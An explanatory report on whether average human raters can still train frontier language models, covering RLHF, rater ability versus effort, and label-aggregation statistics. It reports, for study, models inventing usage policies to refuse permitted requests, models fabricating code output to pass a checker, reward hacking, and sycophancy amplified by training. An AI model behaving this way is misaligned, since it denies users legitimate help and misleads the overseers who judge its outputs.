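# Can the average human rater still provide a useful training signal for frontier language models?

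## What do human raters contribute to a language model's training?

A large language model produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, a long first stage of training on an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. The pretrained model contains a great deal of information but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

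That further training is called post-training, and much of it has depended on raters. A rater (also called an annotator or labeller) is a person paid to compare, score, correct or write model outputs, for training or for evaluation. An average rater has no specialist credentials in the subject of the output, while an expert rater has training or professional experience in it. The same person can be both, as when a nurse is an expert rater of advice on dressing a wound but an average rater of advice on a lease.

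### From one choice to a trained model

The best-known use of raters is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people are predicted to prefer. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the environment provides a numerical reward, such as the score in a game. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced that score with the choices of a person who compared two short stretches of behaviour and picked the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's InstructGPT, which applied the method to general instructions and whose training procedure became the standard one.

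Raters begin by writing good answers to a set of prompts, and the laboratory trains the pretrained model to imitate them. This teaches the model to respond to questions with answers. Raters then compare the model's outputs. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Output A recommends cold water and a mild detergent, and output B recommends household bleach. The rater picks A because bleach damages wool. Laboratories ask for comparisons because, as Lambert puts it, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The choice is relative, so when both outputs are wrong, the rater still picks the less wrong one.

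One choice about one jumper is not much use by itself. The laboratory collects many thousands and fits a reward model to them. This is a second language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the reward. What connects rewards to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which takes the probability that a rater prefers A to B to be the logistic function of the difference in reward:

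P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 0.73 probability that a rater will choose A, or about 73 raters in 100. Raising both rewards by 50 points would leave this probability unchanged, because it depends only on the difference. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gave it, which in this example is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B.

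When the gap between the two rewards is 1, each choice of A pushes them apart with a force of 0.27 (one minus 0.73), and each choice of B pushes them together with a force of 0.73. If 73 raters choose A and 27 choose B, the pushes cancel and the gap settles at 1. The gap therefore measures how often raters chose A over B, not how much better A is or whether A is right.

In the last stage, the language model responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the outputs, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards outputs that score well. Raters don't judge any of these outputs, and InstructGPT's last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The reward model exists because reinforcement learning needs more judgements than people can supply. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how many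 judgements it takes by having a strong language model stand in for an expert and score every output directly. Training a small model to write short stories, or a somewhat larger one to plan experiments, took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs.

OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called the reward model, which stands in for human raters, "just a vibe check", a measure of what looks good to people rather than of whether the problem got solved (reposted in Willison, 2024). If a language model is trained against the reward model for too long, it learns to produce bad outputs that score well. The usual precaution is to penalize the language model for drifting too far from its original behavior. InstructGPT's training, for example, subtracted from each reward a term that grew as the model's outputs became less like those it produced before reinforcement learning.

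### The other jobs

Raters do more than choose between two outputs. InstructGPT's raters wrote prompts as well as answers, because at first too few customers were sending OpenAI the kind of instruction it wanted to train on. They also scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made something up or gave harmful advice. This comes close to using a rubric, a list of criteria for judging an output, often written for a single prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some of its criteria are quick to check, such as whether there are exactly five artefacts, while others require taste, such as whether the language stimulates curiosity.

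Raters also mark reasoning. When a model works through a mathematical problem in steps, a rater can label each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a reward model trained on those labels scores the steps as well as the final answer. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe, who trains language models for a living, describes how a friend did such work for Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, while studying mathematics and philosophy at university. The friend invented a problem with a single final answer. The model was given that answer and tried to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it. He marked the first line where the reasoning failed and wrote the correct step, and the model tried again from there. It usually reached the end after three or four corrections. This is one person's experience, reported secondhand, but it suggests how much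 more the work can involve than choosing the better of two responses.

### InstructGPT's forty contractors

The InstructGPT paper describes its raters in unusual detail, which makes it a useful record of what human feedback looked like in 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. Candidates took a four-part screening test. They flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs by quality, and the researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7, and said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on the flags and on the rankings, and 6 out of 7 on the written answers.

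So the test selected people who agreed with the researchers and handled sensitive material well. It did not select for subject knowledge, and the prompts required little of it: 46% were for generating text, such as a story, and another 11% were for brainstorming. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, 17 had a university degree and none had a doctorate. By this report's definition, they were mostly average raters, though carefully chosen.

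The raters ranked between four and nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so this is an efficient way to collect them. The raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, from the same suppliers but not given the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high, and point out that researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time.

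Papers report agreement between raters because it is easy to measure, but it is at best a loose guide to accuracy. Two raters choosing at random between two outputs would agree half the time. If raters made mistakes independently, and at the same rate on every pair, 72.6% agreement would mean that each rater picked the better output about 84% of the time. But their mistakes may not be independent. If raters all believe the same confidently stated falsehood, they will agree and all be wrong. And on matters of taste, two careful raters can disagree without either being mistaken.

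### Where people still judge in 2026

Since then, laboratories have automated much of this work. Where a program can check the result, they use a verifiable reward, which is a training score from an automatic check such as running tests on code or comparing a final answer with the known one. Training in mathematics, logic puzzles and programming now relies on these rewards, but they are hard to apply to essays or advice. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that the predominant method for such outputs is still reinforcement learning from human feedback or from AI feedback, in which a language model judges outputs in place of a human rater.

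The case for AI feedback rests partly on its being cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement by a strong language model costs less than a cent. Language models now write many of the sample answers that raters used to write. They also write a rubric for each prompt and score outputs against it, which lets laboratories run reinforcement learning on questions that have no checkable answer.

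People still contribute to training. Lambert reports that the best results on broad evaluations come from sending the hard items to people and the rest to a model, and that companies treat their human data as a serious technical advantage. Besides preferences, companies now buy prompts, which determine what a model practises on, and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a clause reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, lists three uses of hired workers: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Lambert says the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is not public, so any claim that average raters have become marginal, or that training still depends entirely on them, is partly guesswork.

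Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between the two sources is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI feedback is the reverse. If that were always true, collecting more human feedback would make up for its poor quality. But the rule fits poorly with his own list of habits that models inherit from preference data, which includes long answers, particular formatting and flattery. These habits are biases, and at least some of them come from people.

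### Ability, effort and working conditions

The rater in the jumper example might pick B, the bleach answer, for several reasons. She may not know what bleach does to wool. She may know but have skimmed the answer and missed the word. Or she may have been willing to look it up, but the time limit didn't allow it.

A rater's mistake can come from limited ability, low effort or poor working conditions. Ability is how accurately a rater would judge an item with full attention, enough time and clear instructions. Effort is how much attention and work a rater gives an item, relative to what they could give. Working conditions include time limits, pay, instructions, tools and how tasks are assigned, and they can reduce effort or prevent raters from using their ability. The three causes look the same in the data because the reward model learns only from the recorded choice, such as "B".

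Raters' instructions deserve more scrutiny than they usually get, because they can affect which answers raters prefer. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when producing training data, but to do the opposite in the final evaluations. A rater who preferred a helpful but false answer while producing training data was following instructions, not being ignorant or lazy. Pay can also distort the work. According to circe, Outlier considered a problem too easy if the model solved it quickly, and paid nothing for it no matter how long it had taken to write.

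Raters' judgements are a useful signal if training on them improves the model by a standard the raters did not set. In the jumper example, somebody could test the model's answer by washing the jumper. It is not enough for the model to get better at predicting or pleasing the raters, because training against their choices tends to bring that about whether the choices are good or bad.

InstructGPT mostly passed a test of this sort. Its raters preferred the largest version's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, but that was the raters' own verdict. Stronger evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, on which InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. RLHF made the model worse on some older benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining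 back in reduced these losses considerably but didn't eliminate them.

The outside standard has to be truly independent. Liu and colleagues used a large language model as a "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores, used those judges to train language models, and then had the gold-standard judge score the results. When the smaller judges scored outputs without reasoning first, the familiar failure appeared, with training scores rising while gold-standard scores fell. When the smaller judges reasoned first, the gold-standard scores rose too, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the trained model was refusing requests, inventing a usage policy that forbade them, and then assessing its own refusal as appropriate. The gold-standard judge gave these outputs high scores. So did GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that had played no part in the training. On a public test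 of creative writing, it preferred the trained model's outputs to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

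## What do the two sides claim about rater ability and rater effort?

Some people think the limit on human feedback is ability. In the strongest version of this view, models' outputs are, or soon will be, too hard for ordinary people to judge however carefully they read. More time or pay would change little, and the problem would get worse as models improve. Others blame effort and working conditions, arguing that most bad judgements come from people who skimmed, guessed, hurried or followed poor instructions, and that the same people would do far better under better conditions. They think it is too early to call people unfit to judge models, because so few have had the chance to do it properly.

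Hardly anyone holds either position in its pure form, and several of the people below hold some of both.

### Which mistakes could better management fix?

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could deal with within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would take a method that is no longer RLHF to overcome. It classifies rater mistakes from "limited time, attention, or care" as tractable and people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks as fundamental.

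They call careless mistakes tractable because better working conditions and quality checks would reduce them, but they admit that this classification is "marginal" because people will always make some mistakes. Raters get bored and lose focus, and companies often pay them per item, which rewards cutting corners. Some raters hand the job to a chatbot, which defeats the purpose of asking a person.

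For difficult tasks, their reason is that human intelligence is limited. They don't expect people to evaluate a superhuman model properly on complex work, even with perfect information and plenty of time. They also consider it a fundamental problem that models can mislead raters. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever wins raters' approval, including sounding confident when wrong. This makes the argument about ability considerably stronger, because training pushes the model towards outputs that exploit raters' blind spots. The damage would be limited if bad outputs fell into those blind spots only by chance.

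The survey is useful, but its division of raters' mistakes into tractable and fundamental is debatable. Casper and colleagues don't estimate what share of the mistakes belongs to each category, and some could fit in either. They count common misconceptions as tractable, although a rater who sincerely believes a falsehood may go on believing it after ten more minutes of careful reading. Their fundamental category includes outputs that a rater could judge after extensive research. That research may not be feasible in practice, but this sounds more like a problem of time and money than a fundamental limit.

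They also class the tradeoff between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental. This fits poorly with their definition, since budgets would still be limited without RLHF. But the tradeoff points to a weakness in the effort position. If careful judgements are possible but laboratories won't pay for enough of them, the training data will be just as bad as if they were impossible.

Their argument about ability mainly concerns superhuman models doing complex tasks, so someone could accept it entirely and still believe that carelessness causes most of the mistakes raters make when comparing two ordinary emails.

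### Habryka and Hilton on who the raters are

In 2022, Oliver Habryka and Jacob Hilton debated on the forum LessWrong whether RLHF solves the problem of giving an AI system the right goal. They argued in particular about what human feedback consists of in practice. Habryka, who runs the forum, thought RLHF was no great advance. He wrote that in practice it meant hiring workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and having them think about each item for a few seconds.

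Hilton replied that this was mostly wrong. Some researchers did use feedback of that quality, but only in experiments on other parts of the method, and he didn't think any of them considered it adequate for anything else. He said most of the practical difficulty was getting people to reward the right thing, and doing so at sufficient scale.

Hilton's example was WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. He was one of four researchers who jointly led the project. He pointed out that most of its contractors had at least an undergraduate degree, and that they had to work from a 17-page manual and pass a trial that the researchers checked by hand. They then spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison.

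*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gives further details that support him. The paid trial lasted a few hours. OpenAI then paid contractors by the hour, which removed the incentive to rush that Casper and colleagues complain of. In surveys, the vast majority said they enjoyed the work and thought the pay fair, though the surveys left out anyone who had completed fewer than 32 tasks. At ten minutes each, the project's 21,548 comparisons come to about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person.

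Habryka conceded that he should have written "minutes" instead of "seconds", and that the difference of about two orders of magnitude was important. He now described the raters as Mechanical Turk workers with about half an hour of training who think about each item for a few minutes. But he did not accept that WebGPT's contractors were a different sort of person from Mechanical Turk workers. He said that most Mechanical Turk workers also have degrees, that they often get long instructions, and that people from Upwork had done no better in surveys he had run. As evidence, he quoted a passage about contractors from Upwork and Scale AI that he thought came from the WebGPT paper. The passage actually describes InstructGPT's raters, while WebGPT's came from Upwork and Surge AI.

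Hilton estimated that about a third of the effort in WebGPT went into the ways its data collection differed from Habryka's original description, or about two thirds counting the citations that the model supplied to help raters. He therefore thought that the description misrepresented what RLHF researchers were trying to do, even if the distinction mattered little to Habryka's argument.

By the end, Habryka and Hilton disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka guessed that they both thought most research had relied on raters with little context, and that this was very unlikely to scale. Hilton was most excited about having models help raters. He called this the main hope for keeping up as models become more capable, which suggests he didn't expect unaided raters to keep up. They still disagreed about how much such improvements would change. Habryka saw strong arguments that most approaches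 that scale well for a while eventually stop scaling.

Habryka's pessimism didn't depend on his opening complaint about raters' effort and working conditions. When Hilton corrected the complaint, Habryka said his overall answer had barely changed. Hilton showed that at least one project had careful raters, but not that careful raters are good enough. If anything, the better their working conditions were, the harder it is to blame their remaining mistakes on carelessness.

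The WebGPT paper reports that its raters, who spent ten minutes on each comparison, agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement. InstructGPT's raters had agreed with each other about as often. The tasks were too different for this to be a fair test of effort, and WebGPT's raters might have agreed much less if they had hurried. Still, they often disagreed despite the time they spent. Much of that disagreement may have come from close calls and differences of taste, since the raters disagreed with the researchers about as often as they did with each other.

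WebGPT's raters also had an easier task than judging whether an answer was true. Nakano and colleagues asked them whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, because they thought that asking contractors to research each claim independently "would have been difficult and subjective". A person who doesn't know why octopuses have three hearts can still see whether a quoted passage supports the model's explanation. This was a sensible way to get more from the raters' ability, but it also means that Hilton's best example of careful human feedback worked partly by avoiding the hardest judgement. A careful rater could still approve a false answer if its source looked reliable but was wrong.

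### What the data companies say, and sell

Surge AI, a company that sells human data to laboratories, supplied 46 of WebGPT's 56 contractors and about three quarters of its data. Its founder, Edwin Chen, had worked at Google, Facebook and Twitter. In *Surge* (Chen, 2020), which announced the company, he recalled waiting three months for an outside supplier to label 10,000 rows of text and finding that half the labels were "complete spam". This was a clear failure of effort, but his remedy was a "skilled, motivated" workforce, which implies that both ability and effort need fixing.

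Chen still combines ability and effort. In *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025), an interview on Lenny's Podcast, he said it was completely wrong to think that a company could "throw bodies at a problem" and get good data. He gave the example of an eight-line poem about the moon. Almost anyone can check the length and subject, but Chen wants raters who can tell whether the poem is original, surprising and moving. To find them, Surge AI tracks how its workers type, how quickly they answer and how reviewers rate them, and trains models on their output to see whether the models improve. Chen described two aims, removing the worst work and finding the best people. Catching spam is mostly about effort, and matching a poet to poems is mostly about ability. He didn't estimate how much each contributes.

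Surge AI makes its bluntest claim about effort in an attack on LMArena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one, producing a leaderboard that laboratories care about. Surge AI claims that voters spend two seconds skimming, are "not even trying", and reward length, bold type and emojis. In one of its examples, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular pan has an area of 117. Most adults could find that mistake without expert training, but they would need to stop and think.

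Surge AI examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected if voters had chosen between the two answers by tossing a coin. By Surge AI's standard, then, these votes were worthless. But Surge AI doesn't explain how it picked the votes, and it was the only judge of them. The voters were also unpaid, unscreened volunteers, so their carelessness is weak evidence about professional raters.

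In a later post, Surge AI introduced a rival leaderboard called Antidote, on which experts judge answers in their own fields and can spend hours on a single response. The post quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who suggested that LMArena's voters might be "ignorant, lazy, and superficial". Antidote tries to fix ignorance and laziness, which are separate problems, at the same time. Its raters know more, take longer and use prompts from their own lives, so if they judge better than LMArena's voters, we can't determine from the comparison which of these differences is responsible.

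One of Surge AI's success stories shows how hard it is to separate ability from effort. A model answered a question about repairing dopamine receptors with a dense essay full of citations. Specialists in pharmacology and neuroscience followed the links and found real papers that were unrelated to the claims. Surge AI credits their expertise, and it may have taken expertise to see that the advice was harmful. But the first step was clicking the links, which a layperson could have done too.

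Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate models, puts more weight on ability. He told Fortune (2026) that the real opportunity was to teach models "judgment, nuance, and taste". Mercor changed its business when it saw AI training move from low-skill crowdsourcing to specialised expertise, according to a summary of an interview with him (TBPN Digest, *Mercor's 21-year-old founder*, 2025). It now pays poets $150 an hour (Conversations with Tyler, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*). Other evaluators grade work such as legal briefs and financial memos against detailed rubrics (Fortune, 2025).

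Each founder's company sells a remedy for the problem he describes. Surge AI sells training data, evaluations and systems for monitoring workers, and by Chen's account had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024. Mercor sells access to experts and reached a valuation of $10 billion in 2025. This doesn't make either founder wrong, and laboratories presumably see some benefit in what they buy. But they buy expertise, screening, time and good pay together, so we can't tell from their spending which of these matters. A poet paid $150 an hour, for example, probably knows more about poetry than an average rater and also has more reason to read a poem twice.

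### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about whether people can still supervise models often slide between three claims:

- Raters know less than the model.
- Raters cannot judge the model's outputs.
- Training on raters' judgements no longer improves the model.

They can sound like steps in one argument, but none of them entails the next.

A rater can know less than a model and still judge its work, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. The judgment depends on what the rater knows, or can find out, about that particular answer. One of Antidote's raters asked a model for small towns near an office in upstate New York. The model could presumably write about far more towns than the rater had visited, but the rater lived in the area, checked the restaurants it recommended, and found that most did not exist.

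Training on raters' judgements can be useful even if the raters are bad at judging outputs. Suppose that raters pick the better of two outputs only 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of 25 of them would be right about 85% of the time. If each rater were right exactly half the time, more votes would add nothing, and if they shared a misconception, more votes could make the result worse. The claim that raters "cannot judge" outputs could describe any of these cases, and it may be true of only part of an output. A rater who can't follow a proof may still notice that the explanation around it is unreadable, and training on that judgement could make the model clearer without making it better at mathematics.

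Raters can also judge badly without knowing less than the model. The voters who chose the wrong cake pan, for example, may have known how to calculate an area. The main reason to keep the claims separate is that a wrong vote supports the view that models have surpassed their raters only if it came from ignorance. Training can also stop helping while raters still judge well, for instance because the laboratory has trained too long against an imperfect reward model, or because the model already does everything those raters would ask of it.

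Karpathy, quoted by Surge AI, complained that teams which focused on LMArena were getting "better LM Arena models" instead of better models overall. His complaint is about the results of training, and it would hold whether the voters were ignorant, inattentive, or had no settled preference. Casper and colleagues say that people cannot judge hard outputs, and they call this problem fundamental. They conclude that solving it would mean no longer using human feedback in the way RLHF does, but they also say that improving RLHF can alleviate many of the problems they call fundamental. So even on their account, a rater who often fails on hard tasks may still be useful for training.

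## How do low ability and low effort damage the training signal differently?

A laboratory can train on bad judgements if their errors cancel out. Random error favours neither output, so it tends to cancel when the laboratory combines many judgements. Systematic error skews raters' judgements in the same direction, so collecting more judgements doesn't remove it. Careless raters mostly produce random error, while raters who find the task too difficult produce more systematic error. Both patterns have exceptions, which a small model can help explain.

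### Two groups who are right 70% of the time

Suppose that a rater compares two outputs, one of which really is better. She pays attention with probability e, and when she does, she picks the better output with probability a. Otherwise she guesses, and is right half the time. Her accuracy is

p = ea + (1 − e)/2

Here e stands for effort and a for ability. A rater who attends to half of the items and gets 90% of those right has an accuracy of 0.45 + 0.25, or 70%. A rater who attends to everything and gets 70% right has the same accuracy, as does one who attends to 80% of the items and gets 75% of those right. An audit that finds 70% accuracy can't distinguish these raters, because it supplies one number and the formula has two unknowns.

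If a less able rater were right 70% of the time on every item, her votes would look just like those of a careless rater with the same accuracy, and the difference wouldn't matter for training. But ability usually depends on the item. Suppose a group of fully attentive raters gets 80% right on four fifths of the items and only 30% right on the remaining fifth, which makes 70% overall. The items in that last fifth are misleading. For example, one might pair the popular belief that people lose most of their body heat through their heads with a correct answer that sounds less familiar.

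Now suppose that several raters vote on each item, independently of each other, and the laboratory keeps the majority's choice. This is how often the majority is right:

| Votes per item | Careless raters, all items | Attentive raters, ordinary items | Attentive raters, misleading items | Attentive raters, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 90% | 22% | 76% |
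| 11 | 92% | 99% | 8% | 81% |
| 25 | 98% | over 99% | 2% | 80% |

With 11 votes, the careless raters reach about 92% accuracy and the attentive ones about 81%. More votes would bring the careless raters as close to 100% as desired, but the attentive raters would get slightly worse and level off at 80%, with every ordinary item right and every misleading item wrong.

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that adding independent voters makes a majority more accurate when each voter is right more than half the time, and less accurate when each is right less than half the time. If three voters are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is below p whenever p is below one half. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining people's judgements usually reduced both misses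 and false alarms. But in the parts of the study where the proportion of positive cases was most extreme, some error rates rose as the crowd grew, as Condorcet's result predicts when the typical person is wrong.

*Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical preprint, gives a way to measure how much shared errors reduce the benefit of adding voters. If γ is the correlation between voters' mistakes, the vote share of n voters is about as steady as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. For the attentive raters above, γ is 0.19 because their mistakes cluster on the same fifth of the items. By this measure, eleven of them are equivalent to about four independent voters, and adding more raters never raises that number above about five.

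Agreement between raters is a poor guide to label quality here. Two careless raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Two attentive raters agree on 68% of ordinary items and 58% of misleading ones, or 66% overall. The attentive raters therefore look better when the groups are compared by agreement, but their labels are worse once each item has several votes.

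### From votes to rewards

RLHF often doesn't take a majority vote on each pair of responses. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), the usual approach assumes that one judgement per pair is enough. The reward model instead combines judgements across similar pairs. If a rater carelessly approves bleach for one wool jumper, correct choices about other jumpers will outweigh the mistake. But if most raters think bleach is good for wool, the reward model will learn that as it would any other preference.

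Under the Bradley-Terry model, random guessing shrinks the reward gaps between outputs. Suppose an attentive rater prefers output A with probability q, and raters attend with probability e and otherwise toss a coin. A's expected share of the votes is then eq + (1 − e)/2, which differs from one half by e(q − ½). If the rewards of two outputs should differ by 1, 73% of attentive raters would choose the better one. When raters attend only half the time, 62% choose it and the fitted gap is 0.47. At the same level of attention, a gap of 2 shrinks to 0.80, and no gap can exceed 1.10 because guessing gives even a hopeless output a quarter of the votes. No gap changes sign as long as e is above zero, because A's share stays on the same side of one half.

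The scatter in a vote share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so if guessing cuts the lead over chance to a fraction e of what it was, the laboratory needs roughly 1/e² times as many labels to detect it equally reliably. If raters guess half the time, that is four times as many. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a review of methods for combining labels, gives a formula that leads to the same rule. Each rater adds (2p − 1)² to the strength of the signal, where p is the probability that the rater is right. That is 0.64 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.16 for one who is right 70% of the time.

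The rule works best for close calls. Where attentive raters are nearly always right, guessing increases the number of raters needed by more than the rule suggests. The majority vote of three raters with 90% accuracy is right 97% of the time. If such raters guess half the time, their accuracy falls to 70%, and it takes about 21 of them to match that result. Buying more labels can still solve the problem. For close calls, half-attentive labels would even be better value than attentive ones if they cost less than a quarter as much.

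More labels from the same raters don't help with misleading items, where most raters choose the worse output. If only 30% choose the better output, the fitted score gap between the better and worse outputs is ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. The reward model therefore scores the worse output higher, and more labels only make that estimate more precise.

Reinforcement learning then makes things worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the mechanism mathematically. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(βr), where r is the output's reward and β is how strongly the laboratory optimizes for reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a language model initially gives the popular but false answer to a misleading question 10% of the time, and that answer's reward is 0.85 higher than the correct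 one's. Training raises the false answer's share to 21% at β = 1, 59% at β = 3 and 88% at β = 5. The careless raters would have given the correct answer the higher reward by the same margin, and at β = 3 the false answer's share would have fallen below 1%.

Shapira and colleagues show that optimization increases sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward outputs. They trace this bias in the rewards to raters who favour agreement. Optimization has little bias to amplify if the model almost never produces the bad answer, so a misconception shared by raters does most damage where the model often produces both the right and the wrong answer.

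Random and systematic errors also have different effects in reinforcement learning with automatic checks, where researchers can control the errors exactly. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to add and subtract decimals and deliberately added errors to the program that marked their answers. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. When the program instead accepted wrong answers that were close to the truth, the models learned to give nearly correct answers. Their real accuracy stopped improving too early, and by about step 50 nearly all of their wrong answers were passing.

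In another version, the program accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, though they stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they wrote code, made up its output, and ended with almost no correct answers. Egashira and colleagues found that the program's initial error rate didn't predict which outcome would occur.

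Some systematic errors do less harm. When the program rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models stopped using that format and then learned normally. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such experiments, concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise if the model can't turn them into reward. Noise can also do damage. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily as the share of incorrect annotations rose, with measurable losses at 20–30%. None of these experiments used human raters, but a rater who approves of anything that sounds confident resembles a program that accepts anything containing "Certainly", and a model can learn to satisfy either.

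Whether raters' errors are random or systematic matters more to training than what causes them. A rater who can't follow either of two proofs may pick one at random, so low ability can produce random error. A rater who skims and always picks the longer answer is making little effort, but the choice isn't random. If many raters do this, their errors are systematic, and the language model will learn to write longer answers.

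### Finding bad raters without knowing the answers

If several raters judge the same items, a laboratory can do better than counting votes. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) traces the standard method to 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their model treats the true answer as unknown and gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how likely they are to give each label for each possible true answer. The table includes, for example, how often a rater approves bad outputs.

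The usual method for fitting the model starts with a rough guess at each answer, such as the majority vote, and scores every rater against those guesses. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to raters who scored well, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. With two options and no bias towards either, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one rater at 90% can outvote five at 60%.

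Two simpler models resemble the model of effort and ability above. In the spammer-hammer model, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe, each rater either always gives the correct label or always gives a random one. MACE, which *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) uses as a baseline, assumes that a rater either gives the true label or produces noise. This amounts to setting a to 1 and attributing every mistake to low effort. It is a reasonable way to catch spammers, but its results can't be evidence that effort is the problem, because the model already assumes that.

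The Dawid-Skene model assumes that a rater is equally accurate on all items with the same true answer. Item-response models, which come from the study of standardized tests, let items differ in difficulty. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced one called GLAD, in which the probability that rater i labels item j correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ))

Here e is Euler's number, αᵢ is the rater's skill and βⱼ is how easy the item is (this β is unrelated to the strength of optimization). A rater with a skill of 1 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 2 and 62% of the time on one with β = 0.5.

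GLAD worked well in tests by Whitehill and colleagues. In a simulation with fifty labellers and a thousand images, half of them hard, it got 4.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for a majority vote. They also had 20 Mechanical Turk workers judge whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, which depends on a muscle around the eyes. GLAD matched two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for the majority vote. When the researchers added fake labellers who tended to give the opposite of the right answer, GLAD detected the pattern and reversed their votes.

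But GLAD cannot represent a misleading item. In GLAD, a skilled rater's accuracy falls towards 50% as an item gets harder, but never below it. If nine out of eleven raters choose the body-heat myth, the best explanation under GLAD is that the item was fairly easy and the myth is true.

Dawid-Skene has a similar weakness. It assumes that raters' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed, and shared misconceptions violate this assumption. Given many votes per item from the attentive raters in the worked example, it would treat the majority's answer as correct on every item and estimate those raters' accuracy at 80% on ordinary items and 70% on misleading ones. Its estimate of their overall accuracy would be 78%, but their true accuracy is 70%.

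The votes alone can't show whether raters are reliably right or reliably wrong. The same votes would be just as probable if every answer were the opposite of what the program infers and every rater were wrong as often as it infers they are right. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends these models but still has to constrain them to rule out raters who are reliably wrong. That assumption is sensible for raters in general but mistaken for misleading items. Outside information can resolve the ambiguity, and GLAD lets researchers fix the answers they already know. But known answers about laundry won't expose a misconception about body heat, so the known answers need to cover the kinds of items that mislead people.

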